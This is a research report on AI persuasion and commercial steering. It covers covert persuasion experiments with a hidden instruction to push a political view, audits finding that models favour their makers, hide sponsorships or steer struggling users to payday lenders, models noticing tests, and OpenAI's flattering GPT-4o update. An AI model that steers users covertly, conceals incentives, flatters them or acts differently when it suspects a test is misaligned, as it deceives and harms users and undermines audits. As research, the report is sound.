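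Each version of the chatbot had only about 30 users, so the differences in ratings are suggestive at best. Participants had no rival chatbot to switch to, so the study measured annoyance but not whether users would leave.

People may also be less likely to argue with a chatbot than with a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed questions such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were more persuaded. They apparently saw little point in trying to persuade an AI. A user who doesn't argue is less likely to expose a weak recommendation.

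### Eight weeks of stealth persuasion

Velez and colleagues gave people much longer to notice. They built an assistant with web search and voice features, recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and let them use it for four weeks. They then divided 3,160 of them at random into three groups:

- 1,422 people used a version with a confidential instruction to argue against their existing view of universal basic income. It argued for the policy to opponents and against it to supporters.
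- 1,106 people kept the unmodified assistant.
- 632 people also kept the unmodified assistant, then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income during the final survey.

The model's instruction was to watch for talk of jobs, money, taxes, automation, poverty or welfare. The model could then add one or two sentences on basic income, at most once per conversation and only where they fitted. A second model flagged any closing paragraph on basic income that seemed forced, and the system deleted it before the user saw it.

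The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and many everyday topics lead to it. Even so, few conversations gave the chatbot an opening, and after five weeks only a third of the stealth group had encountered the subject. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic questions on the home page. That raised the figure to 60% by the end, which would otherwise have taken another 11 weeks. Overall, the chatbot brought up basic income in about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

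Stealth persuasion had only about a tenth of the effect of the single open conversation (0.034 SD against 0.36 SD). Weak models were not the reason, because open conversations with the same two models moved attitudes by 0.56 and 0.82 SD in a separate test.

Rarity explains only part of the gap. Velez and colleagues estimate that the argument had an effect of 0.068 SD on people who received it, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose earlier chats offered the most openings got 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as those whose chats offered the fewest, but their views moved no further. The remarks were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation in sentences that named basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

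#### What it cost the provider

Even this restrained version irritated some users. Compared with people who had the unmodified assistant throughout, the stealth group rated the assistant 0.120 SD more biased and 0.128 SD more inclined to persuade them. Their willingness to recommend it and to keep using it each fell by 0.113 SD. For continued use, that was a drop of 0.14 points on the five-point scale, equivalent to one person in seven choosing an answer one step lower. Support for the chatbot's side rose by only 0.05 points. A company that tried this would lose some goodwill and gain very little influence.

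Pushing users harder would probably put more of them off. People rated the openly persuasive chat 1.28 standard deviations more biased than a chat on a neutral topic. The researchers also generated openly persuasive replies to messages that users had sent in the stealth chats. A model trained to predict user preferences scored the stealth reply higher than the openly persuasive one in 67% of cases.

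However, the damage appeared only in what people said they would do. Trust in the assistant did not fall, and there was no detectable drop in use. The stealth group sent about four fewer messages per person, with a confidence interval from 14.5 fewer to 6.5 more. Participants earned $4 for every week in which they held at least ten conversations, so unlike ordinary customers, they had a reason to stay even if the assistant annoyed them.

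Participants also knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material, which may have made them more alert than ordinary customers. The researchers added the questions about bias and future use shortly before the final survey and treat the answers as exploratory. After correction for the number of questions asked, the results only just reach statistical significance, so the commercial cost needs confirming in a study where people can leave freely.

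### Why books are easier than politics

A shopper raises the subject herself by asking which book to read. She expects a recommendation and makes a choice at the end, so the chatbot can spend the whole conversation promoting the sponsor's product. In the political experiment, the chatbot had to wait for an opening and then make its case in a sentence or two. The shopper also has little reason to prefer one unfamiliar novel to another, while a person with even a loosely held political view has a position to defend.

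Steering is also harder to spot when it answers the user's question. Someone who asks for a novel expects to hear one praised, whereas a remark about basic income in a chat about household bills is more likely to seem odd.

Salvi and colleagues cite estimates that 30 to 45% of US consumers already use generative AI to research or compare products. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of US conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, shortly before the midterm elections. About 0.51% of the conversations concerned elections or voting, and in about 0.01% the user asked for a recommendation on how to vote.

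Someone who asks a chatbot which candidate to support has raised the subject themselves, as a shopper does. That conversation would probably be more like the open one about basic income than the stealth remarks, although the user might hold stronger views. So the current protection against political steering by chatbots depends partly on people rarely asking them for political advice.

### Whether persuasion is missing from the real world

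If models can out-argue champion debaters, their effects should be visible outside experiments. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) looked for such effects and found very little.

US campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements for the 2026 midterms, and Republicans accounted for about 90% of it. The polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. Tadepalli argues that Republicans should have beaten their polls if the ads had won many voters over. One campaign that sent voters text messages from a chatbot got replies from 1.7% of them, and 10 to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more, or two to three people for every thousand the campaign targeted.

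Foreign influence operations seem to have done no better. OpenAI's first report on operations that used its models covered five of them, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale that measures how far such campaigns spread. Some used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts.

Tadepalli concludes that experiments test persuasion in unusually easy conditions, because participants have agreed to pay attention. Simon likewise argues that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them. He cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs a campaign $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. That saving would be useful to a campaign but wouldn't transform elections.

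Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. A polling error has many possible causes, and Republicans might have done even worse without the ads. OpenAI can report only the operations it catches, and its first report dates from 2024, when models were less capable. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) also doubts that present systems out-persuade professionals in the real world. But Linch thinks people understand AI's persuasive abilities much less well than its abilities in mathematics or cybersecurity. Linch also counts building relationships and capturing attention as persuasion, and a search for swings in election results could miss both.

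A campaign has to interrupt strangers, while a chatbot provider's users come to it with questions. The shortage of attention therefore restrains the provider's customers who run campaigns more than it restrains the provider. The provider is limited instead by how few chances it has to bring up the topics it cares about.

Velez and colleagues accept that small effects could matter in a close election. The estimated shift in votes is one point, though the true shift could be zero. If every voter used the same chatbot, a one-point shift would change the margin by two points, because each convert takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other. If a quarter of voters used it, the margin would change by half a point, and some elections are closer than that. But the researchers expect smaller effects on a well-known, divisive issue than on basic income.

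Velez and colleagues did not test post-training, which a determined provider could use in addition to a system prompt. Post-training could strengthen each remark, or tilt answers slightly across hundreds of subjects so that the steering did not depend on one particular subject coming up. A single user would probably find such a tilt harder to recognise, since no one answer need look strange, but outside testers would have many more answers to examine.

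The most troubling objection to Tadepalli's argument is that chatbot use is growing. The 2026 results come from a period when few people routinely asked chatbots about candidates. If people come to ask about candidates as routinely as they ask about products, opportunities to steer them will no longer be scarce.

### How readily customers switch

US consumers who pay for AI services often switch providers or cancel, according to a working paper by Mark Egan, Dominic Russel, Claire Shi and Vincent Yao, which Nordqvist (2026) describes in *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear*. The paper uses data on card payments to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. In April 2026, 2.9% of consumers in the data paid for at least one of these services. Lisa (2026), in *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI*, reports that the data cover 174 million consumers and that the biggest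 providers keep fewer than half of their subscribers for a year.

Free users also seem willing to switch. In a May 2026 telephone survey by Taiwan's Fair Trade Commission, 76.7% of people on free plans said they would move to another free service if quality fell (EconoTimes, *Taiwan Survey Finds 76.7% of Free AI Users Would Switch*, 2026). Survey answers are weaker evidence than card payments, but market shares have moved too. ChatGPT's share fell below 50% for the first time in June 2026 as more people chose Gemini (Hale, *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*, 2026).

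These figures suggest that habit and stored preferences don't yet keep most customers from switching. In the basic income experiment, participants who already used another assistant could ask it to summarize their preferences, then give the summary to the new one. This suggests that moving a history between providers can be simple.

None of this evidence shows people leaving because a chatbot steered them. The card data show people following new models, and the questions in the Taiwanese survey were about quality. People who cancel a subscription may also keep using the free version. If users find an assistant with hidden ads more helpful, as some of Tang and colleagues' participants did, easy switching could bring it customers.

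Whether users leave also depends on how many real alternatives they have. In the Taiwanese survey, ChatGPT and Gemini together made up 91.2% of people's main choices. If OpenAI and Google steered users in the same way, most people would have to try an unfamiliar service to escape it.

### Where the threat of leaving is credible

Users are a credible check on clumsy political steering. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, where anyone could see they didn't belong. Steering this obvious offends users, who can easily leave, and subtler steering would change few minds. Self-interest should deter most providers, although an owner who cares more about a cause than about revenue might accept the loss.

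The check is much weaker for product recommendations. In the earlier example of two companies that live on commissions, being honest earned more only if at least 34 of a rival's 50 users switched. In the book experiment, 22.3% of users noticed the steering. At that rate, only about 11 of the 50 would switch, even if everyone who noticed left. If each visit gave every user a fresh 22.3% chance of noticing, about 72% would notice within five visits. But the same suspicious people would probably notice each time, so the real figure would be lower.

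Whether users notice steering and leave also depends on what the company is selling. A buyer soon finds out that a recommended laptop is slow, and may blame the assistant. Someone who takes a useless supplement or pays slightly too much for insurance may never find out, so the steering can continue for years without the company losing a customer.

A minority of users could still do a lot of damage by complaining in public. Among a million shoppers, about 223,000 would suspect the persuading chatbot. But roughly 100,000 would also suspect a chatbot that only listed sponsored books first, and 146,000 would suspect the one that hid its intent. A journalist or regulator reading the complaints would struggle to tell those last two chatbots apart without putting the same requests to each many times and comparing which products it favoured.

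## Audits comparing different companies' models

In an audit, researchers put the same requests to several companies' models and compare the answers. They can check the companies' written promises against what the models do, without seeing internal records. Published audits have looked at whether models protect their makers' reputations, favour sponsors over users, or will argue for dangerous views, and at how they move opinions in ordinary discussion.

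### Bad news about a model's own maker

For *Corporate Loyalty*, Lennart Finke and Stephen Casper tested whether models go easier on the company that built them. They registered their hypotheses and methods in advance, then proceeded as follows:

1. They gathered negative news about seven AI companies, mostly from the New York Times and Hacker News, a site where people share technology links. After removing duplicates and adding some stories by hand, they had 206.
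2. They chose three models from each company, including an old one and a new one, for a total of 21.
3. They asked the models to discuss the stories using 25 prompt templates. Some asked for a summary or whether the author seemed fair. Others asked whether to boycott the company or quit a job there.
4. Other language models scored each answer from 1 to 5 on its tone, its content and whether it left out damaging facts. Higher scores meant kinder treatment of the company. The judges did not know which model had written the answer.

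Raw averages would be misleading, because some companies have worse scandals than others and some models are kinder about everybody. Finke and Casper therefore fitted this equation to the scores:

Y = μ + αᵢ + βⱼ + γₖ + νₜ + θχ + ε

Y is the score of one answer and μ is the overall average. The next four terms adjust for the model, the story, the judge and the prompt template, and ε is the remaining variation. The term χ equals ½ if the story is about the model's own maker and −½ if it isn't, so θ, the partiality, measures how much more favourable a company's models are towards their maker than towards others. A value of 0 means no partiality, and 1 would mean the models were as favourable as possible to their maker and as unfavourable as possible to everyone else.

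For example, suppose other companies' models average 2.4 on stories about xAI and Grok averages 3.0, while Grok and the other models each average 2.6 on stories about other companies. Grok is then 0.6 points more favorable to xAI than the other averages would predict. The scale from 1 to 5 spans four points, so θ is 0.6/4, or 0.15, which is almost exactly what the study found for xAI.

| Company | Partiality, all three models | 95% confidence interval | Newest model | Other two models |
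|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 | 0.130 | 0.130 and 0.183 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 | 0.048 | 0.065 and 0.133 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 | 0.037 | 0.047 and 0.057 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 | 0.031 | 0.032 and 0.047 |

The study detected no partiality in models from Alibaba (0.004), Meta (−0.003) or Google (−0.011).

OpenAI's figure amounts to about a seventh of a point on the judges' scale, too small to notice in a single conversation. Individual answers could be much more lopsided. One prompt included a blog post about Grok consulting Elon Musk's posts before answering a question on Israel and Gaza, and asked how the user should change their dealings with xAI. Grok 4.3 replied "No changes needed" and praised the company's transparency. Finke and Casper chose this answer as an example because it was unusually favourable, so it isn't typical.

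#### Why models might favour their makers

Finke and Casper offer three explanations, and more than one could be true:

- **The company intended it.** A developer could train or instruct its model to protect the company's reputation. As possible evidence, they cite a passage in Claude's constitution that asks Claude to be careful about causing reputational harm to Anthropic. But that passage concerns harm from Claude's own actions, and the constitution also says Anthropic's interests should get no special weight in Claude's advice.
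- **It is a side effect.** A company might train its model on documents written by employees, who probably speak well of their employer.
- **It arose in the model itself.** A model that knows who made it might come to protect that company as a way of preserving or promoting itself, without anyone training it to.

In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) tested whether a model's preference for a company depends on which company it thinks made it. They asked GPT-4o to match each word in a list of pleasant and unpleasant words with either OpenAI or Google. It favoured OpenAI in 98% of its choices when told that it was ChatGPT, and in 10% when told that it was a competing model.

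A one-line change of name reversed the result, which should not have happened if OpenAI had simply trained GPT-4o to praise OpenAI. The experiment fits better with a general tendency to favour whatever the model takes to be itself, which would be a side effect or something that arose in the model. But the experiment tested word matching, which is very different from discussing a scandal. A company could also still add deliberate bias on top of such a tendency.

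The tendency also slightly affected more practical judgements. GPT-4o rated a proposal for security software at 5.74 out of 7 when the software ran on GPT and 5.62 when it ran on Gemini. When told that it was Gemini, GPT-4o rated the GPT version at 5.60 and the Gemini version at 5.88. Telling models to be neutral barely reduced the tendency.

#### What a test through the API can miss

Lehr and colleagues also found that a model can show a bias on its public website but not through the API, the connection that software developers use, which is a problem for anyone who audits models. On ChatGPT's website, GPT-4o favoured its own name over Gemini's in 98% of its word choices. Through the API, the figure was 53%, which was no different from chance. The likely reason is that the website's system prompt identifies the model as ChatGPT and the API doesn't, since the bias returned when the researchers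 supplied that information.

Finke and Casper also used an API, and their published prompts do not tell a model who made it, so their figures may understate the partiality people see in the companies' own apps. Gemini 2.0 Flash was one of the Google models in which they found no partiality. Lehr and colleagues found that this model did not reliably identify itself, but strongly favoured Google over OpenAI once they told it that it was Gemini. Finke and Casper's result for Google may therefore be partly due to prompts that left out the model's maker. That explanation is less convincing for Google's newer models, which may identify themselves correctly without being told.

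#### Whether newer models are fairer

For all four companies with detectable partiality, the newest model had the company's lowest estimate or tied for it. This could be a sign of progress, but the evidence is weak. GPT-5.5 scored 0.031, almost the same as the much older GPT-4o at 0.032. Only DeepSeek's newest model was clearly less partial than the one before it, and DeepSeek's oldest model had also scored fairly low.

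Newer models may also be better at recognising a test, and may behave differently when they do. At least 23 answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned a possible test. One Sonnet answer raised the possibility that the user was checking whether the model would accept fabricated documents that made Anthropic look bad.

Such suspicion could push the results in either direction. A model might be more even-handed because it expects to be graded, or it might dismiss a true story as fake and so judge its maker too leniently. Finke and Casper's keyword search found apparent doubts about a story's authenticity in 22% of the Anthropic models' answers about Anthropic, compared with 9% of their answers about other companies. A possible explanation other than favoritism is that more of the Anthropic stories appeared after the models' training data ended, but adjusting for those dates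 hardly changed the partiality estimates.

The same two Claude models, and no others in the study, sometimes volunteered that Anthropic had made them and told the user to be sceptical for that reason. Finke and Casper recommend that companies train for this kind of disclosure. Such disclosure gives users a reason to check elsewhere, although the book experiment with "Sponsored" labels suggests that many people will take little notice.

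### Choosing between a user and a sponsor

The models in *Corporate Loyalty* had no instructions to protect their makers. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested what models do when a business gives them a reason to act against the user. They set up 23 models from seven companies as travel assistants. The system prompt encouraged, but did not order, the assistant to prioritise airlines that paid the business a commission. The assistant had to recommend either a cheap flight or a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much.

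Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. The researchers also tested whether models would interrupt a purchase to mention a sponsor, describe the sponsor's flight too favourably, hide its price or sponsorship, advertise a service the user didn't need, or recommend a harmful one. The table compares four companies' models on some of these tests.

| What the model did | Grok 4.1 Fast | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
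|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended the expensive sponsored flight | 83% | 50% | 37% | 28% |
| Brought up a sponsored flight without saying it was sponsored | 37% | 89% | 70% | 98% |
| Answered a maths question but also advertised a study service | 47% | 0% | 39% | 25% |
| Suggested a payday lender to someone in financial trouble | At least 60% | 71% | At least 60% | 0 to 1% |

The percentages in the second row include only conversations in which the model raised the sponsored flight after the customer had asked to book a different one. A payday loan is a very expensive short-term loan. Under the system prompt, the model was to promote the lenders only when this was necessary for the user's benefit.

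No company did best on every test. Claude almost never sent a struggling customer to a payday lender, but it was the worst of the four at disclosing that a flight was sponsored. GPT-5.1 never advertised the study service but often concealed sponsorship. A company could cite only the test that favored its model and claim to have the most trustworthy assistant.

The models did not invent facts about the flights, so a rule against false statements would not have prevented any of this. On average, they recommended the expensive flight to 64% of customers who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. In a separate test, Wu and colleagues gave the customer only enough money for the cheaper flight, and the models still recommended the expensive one about 21% of the time.

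A business can't always protect its customers with a simple instruction. When the researchers told the models to act only in the customer's interest, most recommended fewer sponsored flights, though often not zero. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini usually recommended more, often at rates above 90%. Claude Opus 4.5 without extended reasoning recommended fewer sponsored flights whichever side the researchers told it to favour.

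In the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, five companies' models did not differ significantly in how well they promoted sponsored titles. The instructions may explain the contrast with Wu and colleagues' results. Salvi and colleagues told their models outright to persuade, while Wu and colleagues left theirs some discretion. A developer's training seems to matter most when the business's instructions leave the model a choice.

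A travel company may reasonably want its assistant to promote its partners, as a human agent would, so a model that recommends a partner's flight in this audit isn't necessarily breaching its developer's policy. Concealing the commission is harder to defend, because the customer then doesn't know to be cautious. The researchers wrote the sponsorship instructions, so the results show how the models would respond to such a deal, not whether any developer has made one.

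### Arguing for dangerous views

In *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025), Kowal, Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tested whether models would try to talk someone into extreme views or serious crimes. They counted attempts to persuade and did not measure success, because testing such arguments on real people would be unethical. They argue that an attempt that fails on one listener may still work on another, and that a model can easily make many attempts.

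The test has 600 topics, 100 in each of six categories. These range from harmless facts and opinions, through controversial subjects and conspiracy theories, to requests to remove human control over AI and incitement to serious violence or abuse. The researchers told each model to persuade a user played by another model. A third model judged whether each message was an attempt to persuade. Its judgments matched the majority view of three human raters 84% of the time.

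Every model argued for the harmless claims. In the 2025 results for the most harmful topics, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused nearly all the requests, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted to persuade in around 30% of cases, and GPT-4o did so on 59 of the 100 topics. Yet GPT-4o refused every time the researchers asked it for direct help with the same acts. OpenAI had evidently trained the model not to assist with these crimes, but that training did not reliably stop it from encouraging someone to commit them.

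#### Opposite changes at different companies

Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) told Google about their worst results. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* reports that Google quickly began working on the problem, and that the latest version of Gemini 2.5 already argued for extreme views at least 50 percentage points less often than earlier versions they had tested.

*Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on newer models. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 made almost no attempts to persuade on the most harmful topics. The improvement did not last in Gemini 3 Pro, which complied with nearly all the requests, compared with 35% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

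Gemini 3 Pro's rate depended on how the researchers ran it. With a low reasoning setting, which gives the model less time to work through its answer, it made an attempt on about 90% of the most harmful topics. With a high setting, it did so on about 25%. Removing two sentences that framed the task as research and urged the model to try hard reduced the rate to 75%. The GPT and Claude models stayed near zero at every reasoning setting.

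OpenAI and Anthropic also made limited progress. Their new models refused only 15 to 20% of the requests to promote conspiracy theories or undermine human control of AI. But GPT-5.2 rarely promoted conspiracy theories in the later experiment by Costello and colleagues. OpenAI may have changed the model between the versions tested, but the two tests also used different prompts and theories.

#### Why Google's threshold did not catch this

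According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), published two months after the company introduced its manipulation threshold, Gemini 3 Pro did not reach that threshold. The model was better at manipulation than a comparison method without generative AI, but not significantly better than earlier Gemini models.

That finding is compatible with FAR.AI's, because Google's threshold concerns how much a model can change people's beliefs and behaviour, while FAR.AI's test concerns what a model will argue for. King says Google tests its safeguards on dangerous topics, such as terrorism and child safety, separately from its manipulation research.

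The separation makes sense for research, but it means that the threshold doesn't measure whether a model will help an extremist recruiter. Google could release a model that was much more willing to help than its predecessor without crossing the threshold. Outsiders who see that the model stayed below it may wrongly assume that the model won't help.

Kowal and colleagues also question whether Gemini 3 Pro was really no more persuasive than earlier models. In Google's own results, the average odds of changing someone's belief roughly doubled between Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3, but the estimates were too uncertain for the increase to be statistically significant. Kowal and colleagues think a real increase is the most likely explanation. That may be too confident with so little data, but the results are also too imprecise to rule out a large increase.

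OpenAI's models improved on FAR.AI's test after the company dropped its persuasion threshold, and Gemini got worse after Google added one. A company's formal framework was a poor predictor of how its next model would behave. This isn't evidence that thresholds do harm, because Gemini's results had already risen and fallen between releases before Google added its threshold.

### Influence in ordinary discussions

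*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) examines what happens when people simply discuss a policy with a chatbot, whereas most of these tests are designed to bring out bad behaviour. The researchers chose deliberative polling as their standard for good influence because it didn't depend on which policies they favoured. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, discusses an issue in small groups and questions experts with opposing views. The organisers measure the citizens' opinions before and after.

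The researchers took 65 proposals from four past polls, on subjects including taxes, voting, energy and chatbots. They had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six models, which came from six different companies and were not told to persuade. Most participants discussed one of the poll topics, and a control group discussed travel.

About 44% of the people who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. Across the proposals, average opinion tended to move in the same direction as it had in the deliberative polls. The control group, who talked to a chatbot about something else, showed no such pattern. The six models' effects on opinion did not differ significantly overall, even though participants rated GPT-5 as less compelling and enjoyable than most of the others.

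This is encouraging evidence that ordinary chatbot influence can resemble the effect of a fair public discussion, but it doesn't show that the models changed minds in the same way. The deliberative polls narrowed the average gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a 0 to 10 scale, while the chatbot conversations did not narrow it. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may be more likely than political opponents to tell people what they want to hear, though they didn't test this.

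The polls are also an imperfect standard. The choice of reading material and experts can affect their results, and the facts may have changed since the polls were held between 2019 and 2023. A chatbot that gave people better information might therefore move them away from the poll result. In addition, 34 of the 65 proposals concerned AI chatbots, a subject in which every developer has an interest. Agreement with the polls offers some reassurance on those proposals, but finding a bias that helped the industry would require examining them individually.

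### What audits can and cannot establish

Audits can detect biases that are too small for users to notice. Finke and Casper's comparison drew on more than 4,600 answers from Anthropic's models alone. A person who reads one mild answer about an Anthropic scandal can't tell whether the model is biased toward Anthropic or the scandal is minor. Audits can also show when models don't follow their company's policy. OpenAI's Model Spec forbids steering through selective emphasis, but its models still treated OpenAI slightly more leniently.

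An audit describes particular versions of a model, so it goes out of date quickly. Google has withdrawn some of the Gemini 2.5 versions that FAR.AI tested, so nobody can repeat those tests. A company that improves after one audit may also do worse with its next release, as Google did.

These methods would miss some kinds of steering. A tester who uses the API would miss a system prompt in the company's own app that told the model to favour a particular retailer. Testing the app itself would help, as GPT-4o's results on the ChatGPT website showed. But a short test with an invented user still reveals little about how an assistant treats someone whose habits and worries it has stored for a year.

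Comparing companies' models also can't reveal a bias they all share. If every model played down bad news about AI companies in general, Finke and Casper's partiality measure could be zero for all of them. An outside standard, such as the deliberative polls, can expose a shared bias, but researchers have one for very few subjects.

#### Why audits do not reveal the effect of competition

The differences between companies are only weak evidence about the effect of competition. The four companies whose models favoured their makers were all founded to build AI, while Google, Meta and Alibaba had other large businesses first. A company that depends on AI may have more reason to protect its reputation. But there are only seven companies, and such a pattern is easy to find after seeing the results. The companies also differ in their training data, owners and governments, and in whether their models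 know who made them.

To isolate the effect of competition, researchers could run the same audit every month and check whether a company's models became more favourable to sponsors after a rival began selling advertising, while the models of companies outside that market stayed the same. None of these audits did this. Even a well-timed change could have another cause, such as a new training method the company introduced that month.

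The audits are evidence against the idea that competition forces every company to behave alike. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were competing for many of the same customers when two of them nearly eliminated persuasion on the most harmful topics and the third got worse. But refusing those requests costs a company very little revenue, while refusing to favour a sponsor could cost it a great deal. In the sponsorship test, even Claude Opus 4.5, the most restrained of the four models in the table, recommended the expensive flight more than a quarter of the time.

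## Cases in which companies chose under competitive pressure

An audit can show that a model flatters its users or favours a sponsor, but not why the company released it that way. To find out why, researchers need a case in which outsiders later learned what the company knew, what it stood to gain and what it decided. The best-documented case is an update to ChatGPT that OpenAI withdrew within days.

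### The update that flattered users

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users immediately complained that it praised everything. It told one user, who had jokingly proposed opening a cafe that served soggy cereal, that the plan had potential. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes more serious effects, including validating people's doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

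OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged flattery in fairly clear terms, but the model's training rewarded other behaviour. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that the model's behaviour clearly went against OpenAI's stated approach.

OpenAI trains its updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and the training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety, agreement with the Model Spec and whether users like the reply, and some count for more than others. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

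This can happen without anybody choosing flattery. Suppose a frank reply scores 8 out of 10 on the main signal and 5 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 6 and 9. The frank reply scores higher overall, 7.4 to 6.6, if the main signal counts for 80% of the total, but the flattering reply scores higher, 7.5 to 6.5, if it counts for only 50%.

OpenAI could have caught the problem before launch. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. It reports that the new version, known internally as HH, did best in trials with a small share of users, who preferred its replies and were more likely to come back every day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user. OpenAI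 had no test for flattery in its launch process, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI launched HH because of the user trials, and a week later admitted that this "was the wrong call".

Public ridicule led OpenAI to decide by Sunday, two days after the launch, to withdraw the update. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. Market discipline seems to have worked quickly, but users had also helped cause the problem, because those who tried the update in trials liked it and OpenAI followed their preferences.

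OpenAI also rolled back only as far as a version from late March, known as GG, which chief executive Sam Altman still considered too flattering. Going back further would have meant losing improvements in maths, science and coding. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalised and three died. OpenAI and some others say it is still unclear how far chatbots cause such crises and how many of these people would have become ill anyway.

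#### Later pressure to raise usage

The April launch alone is weak evidence that competition influenced OpenAI, because OpenAI would want people to come back even if it had no rivals. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, a later Wall Street Journal article (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), connects the same kind of training to competition more directly. It describes how closely OpenAI followed LM Arena, a public site where people compare answers from two models and pick the better one. GPT-4o did very well there, largely because OpenAI had trained it on similar choices by ChatGPT users. One person who worked on the model called the effect on daily usage a "wow" bump. Some staff had warned that relying too much on these signals could make the model unsafe.

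In August 2025, OpenAI made the less agreeable GPT-5 the default. Many users found it cold, and Altman restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. In October, Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, announced a "Code Orange". According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, he told staff that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The accompanying memo's goals included raising the number of daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

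By December, Google's Gemini 3 had overtaken OpenAI on LM Arena. Altman declared a "code red" and told employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", an approach that had helped make GPT-4o so flattering. This is the clearest documented link between a rival's success and a decision about how to train a model that influences people.

This doesn't show that OpenAI repeated its mistake. The company says it balances user feedback with expert review and has adjusted its training to keep that feedback from having too much influence. In October, the month of the Code Orange, it also reported a 65% cut in the rate of replies that didn't fully follow its mental health guidelines. Such checks may make user feedback safer to use, but outsiders can't see how much weight OpenAI now gives that feedback.

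When OpenAI planned to retire GPT-4o in early 2026, a small group of users begged Altman to keep it (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI said it had taken their preference for warmth into account in newer models, and it let people adjust ChatGPT's warmth and enthusiasm. This gives users more control, but those who choose the warmest setting may be the people flattery harms most.

### Advertisements in ChatGPT

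OpenAI broke no written rule by introducing advertising. Altman had called it a last resort but had not promised to avoid it. The company had a strong commercial incentive to introduce it. According to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’*, internal forecasts suggested that OpenAI needed about $200 billion in revenue by 2030 to become profitable.

Competition at first delayed the ads. The code red memo of December 2025 postponed work on them so that staff could concentrate on ChatGPT's quality. Six weeks or so later, on January 16, OpenAI announced that it would test them after all, on the free and cheapest paid plans in the US. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) set these limits:

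- Ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, and OpenAI labels them and keeps them separate.
- Advertisers do not see conversations, and OpenAI does not sell them users' data.
- During the test, no ads go to users who OpenAI believes are under 18, or appear near topics like health and politics.
- Users can turn off personalisation or pay for a plan without ads.
- OpenAI does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT.

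The test began on February 9. By the end of August, annualised revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) had reached $1 billion, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). By late October, ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, as OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports.

#### Whether the limits have held

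OpenAI has kept its main promise, at least in the reported design. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes an ad system separate from the one that generates answers. It turns the conversation into search queries and looks for matching ads, while a language model trained for the task selects candidate ads. If OpenAI has built it that way, an advertiser can't buy a better review in ChatGPT's answer.

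OpenAI has expanded the data it uses to choose ads in ChatGPT. In January, it planned to match ads to the current conversation. By the launch in February, the system also used past chats and past reactions to ads, and users could switch this off. In August, OpenAI said it would explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with people in ChatGPT. The Next Web (2026) had warned in April that an ad the user can talk to might blur the line between commercial and ordinary content.

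A conversational ad would not necessarily break the promise about answers, because its text would come from the advertiser's chatbot. But it would resemble the chatbot that promoted books so successfully in the experiment by Salvi and colleagues, where "Sponsored" labels made little difference. The promise, which protects users from biased answers, may not protect them from a persuasive conversation next to those answers.

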